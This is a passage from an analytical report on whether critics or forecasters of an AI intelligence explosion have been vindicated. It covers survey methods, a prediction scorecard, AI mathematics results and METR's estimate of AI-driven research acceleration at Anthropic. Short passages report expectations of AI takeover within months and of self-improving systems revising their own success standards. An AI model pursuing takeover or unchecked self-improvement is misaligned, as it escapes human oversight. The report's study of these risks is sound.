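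On the other hand, people who worked in industry were underrepresented among the respondents. If lab researchers are the strongest believers in self-improvement, as the interviews suggest, the survey would understate belief in it. Neither effect is likely to be as large as a factor of two in this survey, because its various groups gave similar answers. An effect that large is hard to rule out for surveys with a 4% response rate or a sample recruited through the organisers' friends.

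### What does silence mean?

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at just six AI venues in a single year. Critics have published at least forty scholarly works over several decades. Even if a different AI researcher had written each one, that would be roughly one critic for every 500 researchers. Published defenders are rare too. Nearly everyone in the field has published nothing about the singularity, so misjudging the views of even a small share of them would change the count by more than the total number of published critics and defenders.

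Some academics who stay silent reject the idea. In a podcast interview, Thorstad says academics have "a pretty high bar" for responding to a view. People often asked him to answer forum posts and blogs, and he chose the singularity hypothesis largely because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it at a standard he thought worth answering. He also criticizes the research behind *AI 2027* in the interview, but a search of journals would not find that criticism. The number of published critics therefore depends partly on how many forecasts scholars consider worth refuting.

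Others are indifferent. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that most AI researchers think about automating AI research. A specialist in medical imaging can have a long career without needing an opinion on it. Such people are neither critics nor supporters, but if they give a probability in a survey, they will be counted as one or the other.

Caution is the hardest reason to detect because it affects both sides. The student who feared looking like a crackpot might keep quiet about believing in an explosion, and the critic MacAskill replied to might have kept quiet about doubting the movement's ideas. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the editors of the issue that carried Ahmed's study suggest that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. People who speak openly about one subject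 can still be cautious about another. Thorstad published against his funders' views, but in his interview he declined to comment on a political dispute at his university because he didn't have tenure.

Researchers have to guess what their colleagues think when those colleagues don't state their views. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would arrive. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Many researchers therefore seem to think their own view is unusual. This is a reason to distrust anyone, sceptic or believer, who reports what "most researchers" think from conversations alone.

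### A fairer count

A fair survey would choose its participants before anyone knew their opinions, for example by drawing names at random from everyone who had recently published in a fixed list of journals and conferences. The list would need to cover philosophy, economics, cognitive science and the social sciences as well as AI. Lab staff would need a separate sample because many publish little. People with two jobs should appear once, with both employers recorded.

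A known critic and a known forecaster should write the survey questions together. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors have already shown that opponents can agree on definitions. Each of the five claims needs its own question, and respondents should be able to answer "never", "I have no opinion" or "the question makes no sense". Those answers should appear separately in the results, because published counts have hidden the differences between them. A general science funder could pay for the survey, or the two sides could split the cost equally.

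The most useful addition would be a second survey round for people who didn't answer the first. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers and 200 reply, 100 of them sceptical. The team then picks 80 of the 800 non-respondents at random and pays them well to answer two short questions. If 56 of the 80 are sceptical, the best estimate is 560 sceptics among the non-respondents and 660 in total. If only 24 are sceptical, the total is 340. These 80 answers would replace the guess about k with a measurement. Even if only 60 of the 80 answered, the uncertainty would be far smaller than it is now.

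To count publications, two readers who didn't know the authors' names could record which claims each work accepts, denies or leaves open. They could include technical reports and serious forum posts so that forecasters' work isn't missing. The results should give separate totals for works, people and distinct arguments, because twenty papers that repeat one objection from Dreyfus add very little to the case against a singularity.

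## How have the critics' predictions fared?

Doubts about AI's abilities have mostly proved wrong over the past five years, but predictions that it would change the economy slowly have so far been right. Hardly anyone had measured self-improvement inside a frontier lab until this year. The first detailed outside assessment found that AI is probably speeding up AI research a good deal, but it can't show whether the speed-up will reinforce itself.

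### One rule for both sides

The table below applies the same rule to critics and forecasters, because selective quotation can make either look foolish. Each prediction had to name an outcome that outsiders can check, and either its date has passed or the outcome has already happened. The predictions come from prominent critics and forecasters, from surveys, and from two recent reviews of the record, one in Williams's essay and the other in Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd isn't neutral, since he co-founded a careers charity within effective altruism and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also marks several of his own forecasts as too slow.

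| Prediction | What happened | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine will probably exist before 2000 | Wrong | Human-level machines soon |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Wrong, though his outer limit of 2030 is still open | Human-level machines soon |
| 80 AAAI fellows, 2016: none expects superintelligence within ten years | Right | Human-level machines soon |
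| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so people should stop training them | Wrong about the job | Rapid economic change |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: a year-by-year scenario for AI up to 2026 | Mostly right | Human-level machines soon |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 | Human-level machines soon |
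| AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve a famous open mathematical problem around 2054 (median) | It happened in 2026 | Human-level machines soon |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: the pace of AI progress up to late 2026 | Progress ran at 70–90% of the predicted pace | Human-level machines soon |
| Most forecasters, 2025: no large effect on GDP or employment by now | Right | Rapid economic change |

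The rule favors the forecasters because a prediction of "not before 2054" can already be proved wrong, while Kurzweil's prediction of the singularity "by 2045" can't be for another nineteen years. The list is also skewed toward famous predictions. People remember Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario partly because it came true, and nobody has collected the scenarios that other people wrote that year.

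Two early forecasters, Good and Vinge, expected superhuman machines by dates that passed without any. Hinton's mistake is more instructive because he was right about the technology's direction but wrong about its effect on radiologists' jobs. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a column on a conservative news site, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton now admits his error. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's many tasks, so the case illustrates the gap between benchmarks and the workplace that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

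### The wall that wasn't there

The best-known claim that deep learning was reaching its limits came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychologist at New York University, in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." He gave no date, so the claim isn't in the table, but it is hard to defend. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

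Marcus deserves some credit for proposing to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols, since today's best mathematical systems use ordinary software and proof checkers. But a deep network still produces most of their reasoning, and he had presented deep learning as close to its limits.

The superforecasters made a more precise mistake, giving a 2.3% chance to something that then happened. One such surprise proves little, because about one in 43 of these forecasts should come true if they are well calibrated. But their other recent misses were also underestimates. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of this year, and it did so in April.

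These errors aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many people made forecasts between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, all of those forecasts were too low, so a dozen such misses may reflect a single mistake about the trend.

He also blames an arithmetic mistake. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months has gained two points, but it has also doubled. Over the next year and a half, it would reach 10% if it kept gaining two points every six months, but 32% if it kept doubling, though growth has to slow as the score nears 100%. Todd didn't fully appreciate this at first. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

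AI experts forecast better than superforecasters but still underestimated the speed of progress. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing just over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. His forecast was too early even for his own company, but it was far closer than a forecast of decades.

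Kokotajlo has the best record of anyone in the table. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in steps, heavy spending on the computing power models use when answering, and American export controls on AI chips. He later led the work on *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors calculate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario, though AI company earnings have grown faster. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

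However, Kokotajlo's record covers only ordinary progress. The runaway progress in *AI 2027* comes after the period anyone can check, and a forecaster can extrapolate a trend correctly for five years without knowing what happens when AI takes over the research. His successes are a good reason to listen to him about the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to believe him about superintelligence.

### What the mathematics settles

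AI has solved two Millennium Prize problems this year, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis, with a human mathematician, in November. It has also solved hundreds of less famous problems. Almost nobody on either side foresaw this. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, some 28 years too late. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

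This is strong evidence for the first of the five claims, that machines can match human intelligence, because original proof was one of the abilities people most often thought beyond them. It also makes early dates for human-level AI more believable. But a proof doesn't improve the next AI model, build a factory or test a drug, so success in mathematics is by itself very weak evidence about runaway growth or rapid economic change.

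There is also reason to expect AI to be unusually good at mathematics, because formal proof checkers can verify its work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers on AI that improves its own outputs, training or research. They rank the signals used to judge whether such a system has improved, from formal proof checkers at the top to the system's own assessment of its work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement where the signal is better. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

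A system that practises against a proof checker can keep getting better at mathematics while progressing more slowly wherever nobody can check the answer. In mathematics, the gap Todd had expected between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas turned out to be small. Nobody has yet shown that the gap between questions with checkable answers and questions without them is also small.

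In nearly all the papers in the survey, a person checked the results and the AI couldn't change the standard of success. Chen and colleagues conclude that open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also revises its own standards, still faces measurable limits on every side. They acknowledge that they can see only what frontier labs publish, which leaves out the most advanced work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

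METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fills part of that gap. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

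METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial jump in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress had already nearly doubled in 2024, when AI agents could do very little research, so a doubling doesn't have to come from self-improvement.

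Readers would need METR's evidence to judge the 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR disclosed the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. The assessment is more trustworthy than a company's claims about itself, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

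METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though some researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. On the fifth claim, that the result may be catastrophic, the review shows only that METR thought the danger hadn't arrived by July.

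### Does a doubling lead to a runaway?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks it might. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more.

1. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. Let software contribute growth of *s* and compute *c*. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, software's new contribution is 2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*. That is three times the old one if *s* and *c* were equal, and 2.5 times if *s* was twice as large. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
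2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress depends on the square root of each, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts it at about ten by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve, which fits. But people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that later models do save programmers time, though METR no longer considers the trial method reliable.

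Cotra says that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her second step makes that less likely, because it implies that ten times the labour produces only about three times the progress. In the standard growth model, a runaway requires *r*, the return to research effort, to exceed 1. If labour counts for half of that effort and compute for experiments stays fixed, *r* has to exceed 2. That is slightly above the central estimate Tadepalli lists for language models, but well within its range.

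Cotra could correctly answer that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which would lower the threshold again, and that Anthropic keeps buying chips. The calculation shows only that a large boost to researchers is compatible with either outcome.

In the small 2025 poll that METR helped to run, experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. Threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Both groups said the chance would be only about one in five even if AI became better than people at month-long research projects.

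Those numbers now look low. Epoch AI's index sped up by a factor of about 1.9 in 2024, and METR finds a further factor of 1.4 across all developers, for a combined factor of about 2.7. For Anthropic alone, METR's factor is 1.9, which brings the combined factor to 3.6. These estimates are very rough, because points on the index don't convert neatly into effective compute and the baselines differ. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

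### Where the sceptics were right

The critics' predictions have fared best on the economy. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of Apollo Global, an investment firm, who sees no financial return from AI in American companies outside technology and no sign of it in productivity growth. "Zero" is probably too strong, but Todd, who has strong reason to look for an effect, also finds no sizable one in GDP or employment.

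This counts against people who expected quick job losses, as Hinton did for radiologists. It counts less against current forecasters, because most of them predicted the same thing. Even Anthropic has written that bottlenecks will set the pace of change for most people after AI begins to improve itself. The evidence fits the slow-diffusion theory well, but it would look much the same in late 2026 if an explosion were two years away.

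Marcus has also made financial predictions. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he recalls warning in 2023 that companies using the same methods and data would end up in price wars and struggle to make a profit. Prices have fallen and competition has grown, as he expected. On November 16, in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the AI bubble seemed to have popped, citing a 61% fall in Oracle's share price since he called the peak a year earlier.

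Three days later Anthropic made its stock market debut. Chan and Huamani (2026) had said in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it could be the largest share offering ever, and it was. But share prices don't test any of the five claims, just as the collapse of internet stocks in 2000 didn't stop the internet from spreading.

### Who has moved?

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls being surprised when a stranger at a 2017 conference asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics disliked such speculation, he explains, because earlier generations of AI researchers had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), he writes that the abilities of current AI make recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

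In a small experiment, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it tested a series of changes, apparently with some success. Conitzer acknowledges that the new model was far weaker than the one that built it. He thinks there is much less direct evidence for AI self-improvement than for AI's threat to cybersecurity, and he leaves open the possibility that self-improvement might stall.

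Conitzer's account is useful mainly as a report on his colleagues. It isn't a recantation, because he wasn't a prominent opponent of the idea. He says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon, although academics are still a bit more cautious than people in industry.

The biggest changes of mind since METR's assessment have come from outside universities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued last year that AGI wasn't imminent, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had long taken the danger seriously, says AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

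According to a Korean news report, 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (2026), 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, predicted in September that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take people months. The report also says that the share of research and development tasks AI finished with people only supervising, apparently at Anthropic, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Hinton's earlier prediction about radiologists was wrong, and it should be clear by late 2028 whether this one is too.

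Other critics haven't changed their views. Besides Marcus, the futurist Ramez Naam published a sceptical essay in September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), and Newport, Pinker, and Landgrebe and Smith restated their doubts this year. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their theory but say recursive self-improvement could overturn it, which makes their position easier to test than most.

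Williams takes a position between the camps. He still doubts that the largest and fastest change in history is a few years away, because extraordinary events are rare. But he thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that sceptics who agree must accept that the chance they are wrong should weigh heavily in public decisions. The sceptics he calls "responsible", including Pinker and Narayanan, dispute only the speed and scale of the coming change.

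That is a large concession about machine ability but a smaller one about the singularity than it seems, because the singularity hypothesis is a claim about speed and scale.

### Which objections survive?

This year's results have refuted the objection that machines can't do original mathematics and the claim that deep learning was about to stall. Walsh's observation that skill at particular tasks does nothing to improve learning methods was true in 2016 but no longer holds. The results don't affect Searle's argument about understanding, because it was not a prediction about what machines would do.

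Several objections have weakened but have not been refuted. Landgrebe and Smith can exempt mathematics from their theory, but doing so would also exempt much of what forecasters care about. Newport may be right that innovations are missing, but AI has made a lot of progress without them. Thorstad was right that nobody had good evidence for the early stages of self-improvement when he wrote. There is some now, but the bottlenecks he describes could still stop the process later. The best current evidence for a bottleneck in judgment is that agents failed to produce an acceptable research paper in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation, though there were only two of them.

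Nobody has yet tested the objections to forecasts of explosive economic growth, because AI can't do all the work that people do. Claims about the danger of catastrophe are even harder to test, because nearly everyone, including most people who worry about catastrophe, expected to get through 2026 safely.

The objection to runaway growth is also untested, but METR could test it soon by repeating its measurement every autumn. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate doubles each year, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth, and the difference should be visible by the second measurement.
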